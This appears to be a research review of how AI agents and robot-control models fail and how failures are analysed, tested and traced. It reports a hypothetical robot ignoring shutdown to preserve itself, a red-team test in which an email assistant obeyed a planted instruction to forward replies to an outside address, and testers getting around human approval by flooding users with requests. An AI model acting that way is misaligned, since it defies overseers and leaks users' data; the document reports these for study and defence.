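For an STPA, the team might begin with the loss it most wants to prevent, which is that a patient comes to harm because care arrived too late. The hazard is that a patient has no appointment by the date on which they need one. In the diagram, a manager sets rules for the agent, the agent sends commands to the booking system, and the system's records and the patients' replies are the feedback. The team then takes the command to rebook and goes through the four kinds of unsafe control action:

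| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | No free slot satisfies every rule, so the agent leaves the patient on a list that nobody reads |
| Given wrongly | The agent books the consultation before the blood test |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent works alphabetically, and the early slots are gone when it reaches Mr Young, the most urgent case |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The consultant recovers and the clinic goes ahead, but the agent keeps moving patients out of it |

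The last row treats rebooking the whole clinic as one long action, since a single booking takes only a moment.

At step 4 the team asks why the agent would keep going. Perhaps the consultant's secretary reopened the clinic by phone and nobody updated the booking system, so the agent's world model still lists the clinic as cancelled. The team could require staff to reopen clinics in the booking system and the agent to check a clinic's status before each booking. To protect Mr Young, the team could require a nurse to rank all 40 patients by urgency before the agent books anyone.

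The old phone number and the misread letter are easy to find with FMEA because each belongs to a single step. An STPA team could find them too, but probably only when looking for the causes of an unsafe command. Mr Young's late appointment is easier to find with STPA. The agent reads his record correctly, picks a free slot, books it and tells him, so a team that checks one step at a time would find no failed step to write down. The same is true of the reopened clinic if the agent acts correctly on the record it has. Either method should reveal the patient the agent leaves on the list.

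FMEA and STPA both start from a description of the work, which leaves out the clerk's unwritten tasks. Neither method will reveal that the system could miss a confused patient on the phone unless someone remembers that the clerk used to listen for confusion. An FMEA team would have to include listening among the steps, and an STPA team would have to draw the phone call as feedback. The hospital should therefore have someone watch a clerk at work before starting either analysis.

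Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system in criminal justice. In both cases, they found previously unrecognised hazards in how the system fitted in with the people and organisations around it. This shows that STPA can find such social hazards, but not that a good FMEA would have missed them.

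Bloomfield and Rushby also think that standard methods can be difficult to apply to AI, because hazards such as bias or offensive language differ greatly from those of older machines. They suggest thinking about what an incompetent or malicious person would do in the same job. A bad clerk might give the early slots to whoever complained most, and an agent might do the same for patients who write "urgent" in every message. The approach works best when the machine has a specific function. A hospital can at least prevent its booking agent from giving medical advice, whereas a general-purpose language model could receive almost any request.

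### Lists made for AI agents

Well before agents built on language models existed, researchers thought that autonomous machines would need their own list of failures. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, argued that such machines have fault modes "not seen in other types of automation". He conjectured that many of these arise because a machine has to choose with limited time, information and computing power. A robot whose goal is to preserve itself, for example, might ignore an order to shut down. Atkinson drew an analogy with human mental illness, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect, and took one of his main examples from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His paper matters now mainly as an early statement of the idea, since later researchers could examine working agents.

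In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The team interviewed outside developers, reviewed code, tried to make existing systems fail, and carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with colleagues from across the company. The paper's overview lists 27 failure modes. Ten are classed as new with agents, such as an impostor agent that takes over another's name and work. The other 17 also occur in other AI systems, but the team expected agents to make them more likely or more harmful.

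Two of their scenarios resemble the hospital example. In one, an agent manages calendars for staff around the world without any rule about whose time comes first, and it favours the Americans. In the other, an agent has to keep adding entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old ones.

Most of the scenarios are hypothetical, but Bryan and colleagues tested one failure mode, the "poisoning" of an agent's memory. They sent an email assistant a message that asked it to forward its future replies about company code to an outside address. The assistant saved the instruction and obeyed it for four of the next ten emails about code. When the researchers told it to check its memory before every reply, which should have made it better informed, it obeyed the planted instruction over 80% of the time.

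*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a paper from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends deciding which agents most need watching while they work by looking at the stakes of their actions, whether anyone can reverse those actions, and what each agent's design enables it to do. The paper lists scheduling as low-stakes and anything that affects a person's health as high-stakes. Rebooking patients fits both categories, so its stakes depend on what the appointment is for. The paper also counts sending messages as irreversible. The hospital can still change a booking after a patient reads that the appointment is off, but it can't take back the message.

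Cemri and colleagues (2025) started from *traces*, step-by-step records of what agents had done. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks in which several agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The modes include ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. If the hospital used one agent to rank patients by urgency and another to book them, the booking agent might ignore the ranking.

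Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this to support its own design, in which several agents do the same step and compare answers. Their prediction is reasonable, but traces from one generation of models cannot confirm it for the next.

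*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives people a central place in its method, whereas none of MAST's traces include them as partners in the work. An analyst draws the activities of the human and the machine side by side and marks every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst goes through a general list of failures, adapts them to the system, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram. The list covers whether people use the machine as its designers intended, and whether its output is accurate, biased, variable, unstable, wrongly confident or poor in unfamiliar conditions.

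They illustrate it with an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If controllers can't understand a recommendation, they may start ignoring the system, even when it is right, or they may make the opposite error and follow its advice anyway. The analyst looking for the cause might find that the system keeps changing the sequence in response to small changes in its input.

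### How complete the lists are

Microsoft's red team and Larwood and colleagues both say that their lists are not exhaustive. Comparing a list with later failures can show what it missed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) does this, drawing on twelve months of the red team's tests of agents in use. The failure that testers exploited most consistently was getting around human approval, which was on the 2025 list. One way was to send users so many requests that they approved them without proper review. Microsoft reports that the tests falsified other predictions, but its announcement does not identify them.

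The new edition has seven more failure modes. Some are due to changes in technology. For example, agents that operate a computer through its screen had come into ordinary use, and an attacker can show them text too small for a person to read. Others are finer distinctions. The 2025 list already included attackers taking control of an agent, and the new one has a separate entry for attackers who redirect an agent's goal without fully taking control. A longer list can therefore mean that machines fail in more ways, that testers have found more of the ways they fail, or that someone has divided the old failure modes more finely.

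*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that finer categories of failure take more runs to find. It sorts the same 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones or 26 detailed ones, and measures how many of the categories a smaller sample would have revealed. Fifty runs were enough to find all the broad and narrower categories, but only 81% of the detailed ones on average. Five hundred runs revealed 95% of the detailed categories, and 2,000 revealed 99%. Rare failures, such as an agent misreading a tool's output, were the last to appear.

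These percentages cover only the categories of failure found in the 3,211 runs. By the formula behind the rule of three, a failure that occurs in one failed run in 1,000 has about a 4% chance of never appearing in 3,211 runs. For one in 10,000, the chance is about 73%. A list made from traces is therefore likely to include the common failures but may easily omit a rare, fatal one. Hazard analysis has an advantage here because an analyst can think of failures that have never happened.

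Other researchers have tried to fit new failures into existing lists. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three failures of its own agents and finds that two fit MAST but the third, in which agents drifted towards a compromise, has no clear place. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues built a taxonomy of 12 failure modes from 695 incidents. They then searched a sample of the reports they had originally passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the taxonomy. This is encouraging, but with only 23 cases, up to about 12% of the incidents they had missed could still need a new mode.

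People who use a list also have to agree on what its entries mean. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a check of MAST in which an AI annotator's labels had an accuracy of 94% against those of experts, with a *kappa* of 0.77. Kappa measures how much agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both figures describe the same labels, chance would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most failures are absent from most runs. In *MAESTRO* (2026), AI judges given the same definitions and runs sometimes disagreed about detailed labels. These checks measure agreement about failures already on a list, so they can't show whether two teams working from scratch would write the same list.

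A listed failure may also be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to its own agents and reports that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repetition may be part of how an agent explores a problem.

No list of possible failures covers everything. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) found no single scheme for faults in an agent's tools, memory, communication and security, and no widely accepted standard for when testers have done enough. These gaps are a good reason to monitor agents in use as well. Srikumar writes in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that relying on constraints alone assumes "you can predict failures", and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted.

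### Possible failures and frequent ones

A good hazard analysis can establish that a failure is possible and explain how it would happen, but not how often. FMEA scores for occurrence are estimates unless someone has data, and STPA does not require any. Microsoft reports that its testers got around human approval at "very high frequency", but they were skilled attackers who were trying to do so. The frequency in ordinary use could be far lower.

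A list of an agent's failures does not show that delegation has added failure modes, because hospitals rarely make such a list for the clerk it replaces. A clerk may mistype a date, lose a note or forget a patient after an interruption, and an agent may do these things less often or never. The same team would have to analyse both arrangements in equal detail, including the failures that disappear with the clerk, to find out whether the change adds failure modes. The hospital would need a separate test to find out how often the agent overlooks the word "urgent", such as giving it a few thousand old referral letters and counting the misses.

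## Laboratory tests of machine perception, reasoning and choice of action

A simple laboratory test is to give a booking agent old referral letters and count its misses. Researchers can learn more by running a machine on the same task twice and changing one thing between runs, such as the lighting or the wording of a request. If nothing else differs, the change explains any drop in the score. An experimenter can therefore show that a condition triggers a failure, which a hazard analyst can only argue.

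Researchers first ran such tests on image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Images altered this way are *adversarial inputs*, which are designed to make a machine fail. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published a test that used everyday damage such as blur, noise and fog, which is an unintended distribution shift. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best models matched or beat people on most of the image distortions they tested. Current tests also require a machine to act on what it sees.

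### Perception: moving the camera

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and produces movements for a robot arm. Developers often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Most recent models succeed on these tasks more than 90% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models after changing the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the picture quality or the instruction. The team then built a public test of 10,030 altered tasks, which later researchers have used to test newer models. The table gives success rates in per cent.

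| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Layout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 28.5 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 68.9 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0, run again | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 76.4 | *ΔWAM* (2026) |
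| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 85.7 | *ΔWAM* |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose reduced success the most. Two further experiments suggest why. When Fei and colleagues put unfamiliar objects on the table, several models did almost as well as before, but when they moved the object the robot had to pick up, success dropped sharply. They concluded that the models had partly memorised where things were. They also blacked out the camera that views the whole scene, leaving only the one on the robot's wrist. Three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time, which helps explain why poor lighting had little effect on them. It had a much larger effect on models without a wrist camera.

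Some of the changes are large, although the researchers call them modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A person would notice the change but would probably still find the soup. Someone steering the arm while watching it on a screen might need a little practice first. These expectations about people come from everyday experience, because the experiment compared models only with one another, not with human operators.

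Changes can also make each other worse. Suppose moving the camera cuts a robot's success rate to 60% of its usual level, and image noise cuts it to 80%. If the two effects were independent, both together would cut it to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair, and success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the effects were independent. Testing one change at a time therefore underestimates the damage when several occur together.

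### How much more training helps

Many of these failures come from a model's training data. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports an example from RoboTwin, a simulated test for two-armed robots. A model called Fast-WAM, trained only on tidy scenes, succeeded 77.8% of the time in tidy scenes but 1.9% of the time in scenes with clutter and new textures. When its developers trained it on both kinds of scene, the gap almost disappeared, with success rates of 91.9% and 91.8%. The second training set was also about ten times larger, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

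Fei and colleagues got less consistent results when they retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Because the training included moved cameras, the higher score shows that the model learned to handle them, but not how it would handle a change that nobody thought to include.

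Newer models have lost some weaknesses, at least in simulation. OpenVLA failed almost completely when the lighting changed, while π0.5 did as well as in normal lighting. Moving the camera still causes many failures. *ΔWAM* lists results for six models on a version of RoboTwin with the same kinds of change as LIBERO-Plus. Their success rates were between 19% and 46% with the camera moved, and far higher with it in its usual place.

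Real robots may still have the lighting weakness that disappeared in the simulator. The same researchers had π0.5 control a real arm that moved ingredients, and scored how much of the task it completed. It scored 0.73 in normal light, 0.53 in red and 0.10 in green. Each score averages only three attempts, so the exact figures mean little, but coloured light may be a harder test than the lighting changes in the simulator.

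### Errors in the tests

Researchers can also make mistakes when they build a test. The published code for LIBERO-Plus accidentally added the settings for each test variation to the instruction, so a robot might be told to put the soup in the basket "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Tests of how a robot handled a changed camera view therefore also tested how it handled garbled language. *Flex-π* (2026) pointed out the fault, and *La-JEPA* counted 8,493 affected tasks out of 10,030.

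Correcting the instructions raised Fast-WAM's score from 51.5% to 70.8%. It scored 97.6% on the unchanged tasks, so the faulty instructions accounted for about 19 of the 46 points it had lost. Models built on a vision-language model, which include most of those Fei and colleagues tested, gained at most 1.4 points. The finding that a moved camera causes failures therefore holds, but comparisons between models are less certain. *CaPtain* (2026) compiles published results in which most robot-control models reach 94% to 99% on LIBERO and keep 20% to 87% of that success on LIBERO-Plus. *GenPA* (2026) warns that researchers have handled the instructions and combined the scores in different ways, and the two very different results for π0 in the table show how much can depend on the run.

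A second large test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave lower scores. It tried 22 changes, each at three strengths, on seven models in 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering part of the picture did the most harm, leaving the models with a third of their usual success on average.

Something else about the altered runs may account for some of this loss. The success rate of one model, TBD-VLA, fell by about a third when the researchers blurred the picture slightly, but hardly any further when they tripled the width of the blur. If blur were the only cause, the wider blur should have lowered the rate more. Comparisons between changes are therefore more informative than the overall totals.

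Written words can also mislead a machine that classifies pictures. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and their model classified the apple as an iPod. A person reads the same label and still sees an apple. The model had learned that words and pictures often go together, but it could not tell a label from the object it was stuck to.

### Reasoning: what the instruction asks for

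A robot that perceives a scene correctly must still work out what it has been asked to do, but the models that Fei and colleagues tested hardly seemed to need the instruction. Rewording it lowered success less than most other changes did. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, the researchers removed the instruction altogether. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before, apparently because it had learned to match a certain movement to a certain scene. The missing instruction made a large difference only in tasks with many steps.

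They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots often went on fetching the original object. People also repeat habits by mistake, such as driving to work on a day off, but someone who had just heard a clear request for tomato sauce would rarely keep bringing soup.

Scores on a related test, LIBERO-PRO, were also near zero when the task changed, partly because of a flaw in the test. *RoboDuo* (2026) explains that LIBERO-PRO's official procedure gives the robot the old instruction but scores it on the new task, so a robot that does exactly as it is told will fail. When *RageVLA* (2026) gave π0.5 the new instruction, the model succeeded 26% of the time. That is still poor, so the weakness is real, but the official scores exaggerate it.

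Chen and colleagues kept the right instruction and added a clause about something else. With one extra clause, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA succeeded less than 2% as often as usual, while the other five models succeeded between 60% and 73% as often. This is odd if OpenVLA-OFT ignores instructions, but a model that makes little use of a sentence's meaning may still fail when the text has an unfamiliar length or form. The two groups also worded their distractions differently, and Chen and colleagues recommend investigating the instruction format.

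Irrelevant facts can mislead language models that do not control robots. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by about 65%. All the models tested are now old, so the result does not show how well current ones ignore such details.

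Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. They had learned at school that a problem has an answer and that its numbers are meant to be used to find it. A language model trained on textbook problems could easily pick up the same habit.

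### Random errors and systematic ones

A machine that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele and colleagues tried to separate the two. Statisticians call a consistent error *bias* and the scatter between attempts *variance*. For numerical answers, the average squared error is

error = bias² + variance

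Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 50, and a model's answers average 52 with a standard deviation of 4. The squared bias is 2² = 4 and the variance is 4² = 16, so the incoherence is 16/(4 + 16), or 80%. If every answer were 52, the incoherence would be zero.

They found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less incoherent in others. Incoherence can rise without an increase in error. If the bias in the example shrank to 1 and the variance to 9, the incoherence would rise to 90% while the total error halved.

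Voting among several answers, as in Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle, removes random errors but not systematic ones. However, a random error may not recur when a tester tries to reproduce it.

### Choice of action: twelve measures of reliability

Most tests of AI agents report only how often an agent succeeds, usually from a single attempt at each task. Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. For example, an agent that handles refunds might always get the same 60% of requests right, so its owner can send the rest to a person. Another might have a 60% chance of getting each request right, so nobody knows which ones to check.

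*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve measures for telling such agents apart, grouped under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Heading | Measure | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on repeated runs of one task |
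| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are from run to run |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and use of tools vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data or tools change format, divided by normal accuracy |
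| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
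| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The formula for outcome consistency gives a full score for five successes in five runs, and also for five failures. Four successes score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three score only 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of requests and always fails on the rest would therefore score 1, while one that succeeds on three of five attempts at every request would score 0.04. An agent whose results were decided by coin toss would average 0.2, because four or five of the five tosses sometimes land the same way by chance.

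Suppose an agent searches, reads and then writes on one run, and reads, searches and then writes on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the three steps, so the order scores about 0.33.

The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy on the altered task by its accuracy on the original. If rewording cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%, the agent scores 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, even if the agent does better on the altered task.

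To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't distinguish the 20 failures from the successes. The discrimination measure detects this problem. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and for this agent it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84.

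For safety, another language model read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and rated them 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. The combined score is

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95 for safety. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, though it may be much worse. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They use the Brier score to measure predictability.

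### What the agents did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. The agents were more accurate on these than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the full set had arisen because the answer key marked correct answers as wrong.

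Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also had a language model write five new versions of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the names and formats of data. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, but small differences in computing still made runs vary.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, meaning that agents often failed on a task they had solved on another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

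Most models coped well when a tool failed or data changed format. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, and the newest broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Many models still had trouble when a request was reworded, but the latest ones did somewhat better. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

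Part of the slow growth in reliability comes from how the researchers built the score. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those measures had little room to rise. But outcome consistency had plenty of room, and it did not improve dependably even in the newest models. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy, which should have made reliability appear to keep up with accuracy.

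Rabanser and colleagues agree that a good enough agent will be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. For example, an agent that helps people brainstorm should not produce the same ideas every time.

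Their results come from two sets of tasks, each tested with one way of equipping the agent, and rely on a language model to judge safety. Agents that work best with some randomness may be less consistent than these results suggest.

People are inconsistent as well. Doctors who see the same scan twice sometimes reach different conclusions, and two clerks may treat the same refund request differently. People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, but that figure measures accuracy rather than consistency. Human consistency is hard to test fairly because a person remembers the last attempt, while the researchers could start the agent afresh each time.

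Inconsistency matters more when a person has delegated more. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful if a person checks its work, but if it acts alone, every failure reaches a customer.

A well-chosen action can also fail if it comes too late. Chen and colleagues delayed the robots' commands by up to five steps, and at the longest delay all seven models succeeded less than half as often as usual. Dropping some commands did less harm. People who steer a machine by remote control also struggle with delays, but they can often adapt by moving and then waiting to see the result.

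### Text taken for instructions

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it has to work on as text, so an agent that reads an email or a web page may follow a sentence in it as if its user had written it. The email assistant in Microsoft's test did this when it saved an instruction from an incoming message and then acted on it. An attacker may have written the sentence, but an agent could also mistake an innocent line in somebody's notes, such as "delete the old version", for an instruction from its user.

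People also have this weakness, and some fall for forged messages from their boss, but a person usually knows who is speaking. A clerk who opens a patient's letter saying "cancel all other appointments" understands that the patient has no authority to order that. An agent needs some way to keep track of whose words it is reading, and it may not be able to work this out from the words alone.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test agents against deliberate attacks. An agent with a high robustness score therefore copes with faults and rewording, but may still follow an instruction planted in a document.

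### The tester chooses the changes

These experiments show that certain conditions trigger failures, but not how often those conditions arise in actual use. A failure rate measured in tests applies to actual use only if each condition is equally common in both. For example, a car that fails more often in snow will have a higher failure rate than it did in tests if it is driven in snow more often.

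The overall score depends on the tester's choices. Chen and colleagues gave all 22 changes equal weight, and ten affect the camera picture, so vision counts for almost half of the total. They note that an owner who expects frequent communication delays should look at different results from one who expects poor visibility. Fei and colleagues adjusted the mix of tasks in their public test based on their earlier findings and sorted the tasks into five levels by how often four models succeeded. The resulting test is good for comparing models, but it is not a sample of what happens in kitchens or warehouses.

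Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of the tests covered matters such as security, speed, privacy or how an agent handles a service failure. An agent may also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a single pass is weak evidence even for the conditions tested.

To estimate a failure rate from a list of triggers, the owner of a warehouse robot would have to record how often cameras get knocked, lights fail and workers phrase a request unexpectedly, then weight the test results by those frequencies. The estimate would still leave out any trigger that neither the testers nor the owner had thought of.

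## Tests of whether a failure can be traced to its cause

When a machine fails a test, its makers must find out what went wrong before they can fix it. Sparrow and colleagues call this *diagnosis* and expect it to be hard for autonomous systems, because the result alone does not show which part of the decision failed. Researchers have since measured how hard it is for AI agents by collecting failed runs and checking how often a language model or another program can find the step that caused the failure.

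### An operator misses a threat

In the IDA paper's example, a radar detects targets and a cueing system draws the operator's attention to them. The paper lists five possible explanations for why the operator might keep missing a certain kind of threat. The right-hand column adds what a record of the machine's inner workings might show for each.

| Where the fault lies | What the record might show |
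|---|---|
| Sensor | The radar received no signal from the threat |
| Perception | The signal is there, but the system took the threat for a lorry |
| Reasoning | The system recognised a missile launcher but concluded that no warning was necessary |
| Selection | The system chose to warn the operator with a tiny icon on a crowded screen |
| Operator | A clear warning appeared, and the operator did not notice it |

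All five look the same from outside, since in each a threat appears and the operator does nothing. Several may also be true at once. The team has to find the faulty stage, because a better radar won't help an operator who can't see the icon. It then has to work out whether the cause is a bug, the wrong algorithm, unsuitable training data, a badly designed display or too little training for the operator.

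Some failures may have no remedy. A radar can easily tell a fast vehicle from the ground, so if it misses one, engineers should be able to repair the fault without making anything else worse. A parked vehicle may look exactly like other objects around it, and there may be no design within the available space, weight and power that can pick it out. Engineers know which problems are easy and which are hard for radar, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that no theory predicts this for many autonomous systems. A team could therefore spend months trying to fix a failure that has no remedy.

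### Why testers need a view inside

To tell flawed perception from poor reasoning, testers need a record of what the machine perceived before it drew any conclusions, in a form they can compare with the real scene. Printing out the machine's world model may not be enough, because the model can look nothing like a person's picture of the same scene, and what counts as a correct model depends on the mission. Without such records, Sparrow and colleagues could only list possible explanations for the fatal Uber crash of 2018, which investigators were still examining.

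Testers face a similar problem with a bad choice of action, which is one that does not serve the mission even though the machine understood the situation. They can call it a bad choice only after checking that the machine did understand.

Testers also need to know whether the world model is false or incomplete. The braking system's model is incomplete because it has no place for the temperature. A model can also be incomplete because it records something too coarsely. A record that it has rained in the past week is less useful to a car than a record that it has been raining for half an hour. Either fault may make a car skid, but the remedies differ. Better perception software might correct a false entry, whereas a missing one may require another sensor, so it helps to discover the gap early in development.

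It can be even harder to tell a bad algorithm from bad training data. A classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers will probably do badly on cougars, even if its code has no bugs and its design is sound. Engineers usually check a trained system on examples held back from training. This works poorly for rare events, because engineers often repeat the few examples they have, which makes the test sets look alike. They may have to try several algorithms and ways of sampling the data to see what helps. Some techniques can partly reconstruct what a trained network bases its outputs on, but they require detailed access to its structure and numerical weights.

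### A misread date

An AI agent's failures can be harder to trace than a conventional program's, even though agents do much of their work in words that people can read. Huo and colleagues note that a conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, while an agent can carry on and produce a wrong result much later.

Suppose that in October a British hospital has four AI agents rebook the patients of a consultant who is away. Her note says "back 03/12", meaning 3 December.

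| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks when the consultant will return |
| 2 | Reader | Reads her note and reports that she returns on 12 March |
| 3 | Scheduler | Searches for free slots from 12 March |
| 4 | Scheduler | Finds 40 slots |
| 5 | Reader | Ranks the patients by urgency, with Mr Young first |
| 6 | Scheduler | Books Mr Young into the first slot, on 15 March |
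| 7 | Scheduler | Books the other 39 patients |
| 8 | Checker | Confirms that no slot has two patients |
| 9 | Coordinator | Drafts the messages |
| 10 | Coordinator | Sends them |
| 11 | Coordinator | Asks for a final report |
| 12 | Checker | Reports that Mr Young needed an appointment by 15 January |

The mistake at step 2 becomes visible at step 12. Someone who starts there will probably suspect the scheduler, which booked Mr Young two months too late, although it chose the earliest slot after the date it had. The reader's report at step 2 looks normal to anyone who has not seen the consultant's note.

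*Failure attribution* means finding the step or component whose error caused a failure. Researchers usually score it by *agent accuracy*, the share of failed runs in which a method names the right agent, and *step accuracy*, the share in which it names the right step. A method that blamed step 5 would name the right agent (the reader) but the wrong step. Agent accuracy can overstate how well a method works, because always naming the agent that makes the most mistakes can earn a good score. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) leave it out of *Diagnosing with Insights* for this reason.

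### How often a program finds the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which later researchers have built on. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and are much longer.

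Zhang and colleagues had language models read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve it to narrow the search. The best method identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time, but found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Picking a step at random from a nine-step run would be right 11% of the time.

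Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the best and worst models probably differed by only four runs. Who&When has been public since 2025, so some models may have seen its answers during training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to keep people involved in attribution.

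Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When records each agent's output but not all of its input, such as its instructions or the documents it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. The misread date would be one of these cases, because the log would contain "12 March" but not the note.

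The TraceElephant benchmark is built from 220 failed runs of three systems and records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. An AI agent that could search the full records found the decisive step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. In both cases it also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its score on the full records fell to 26%.

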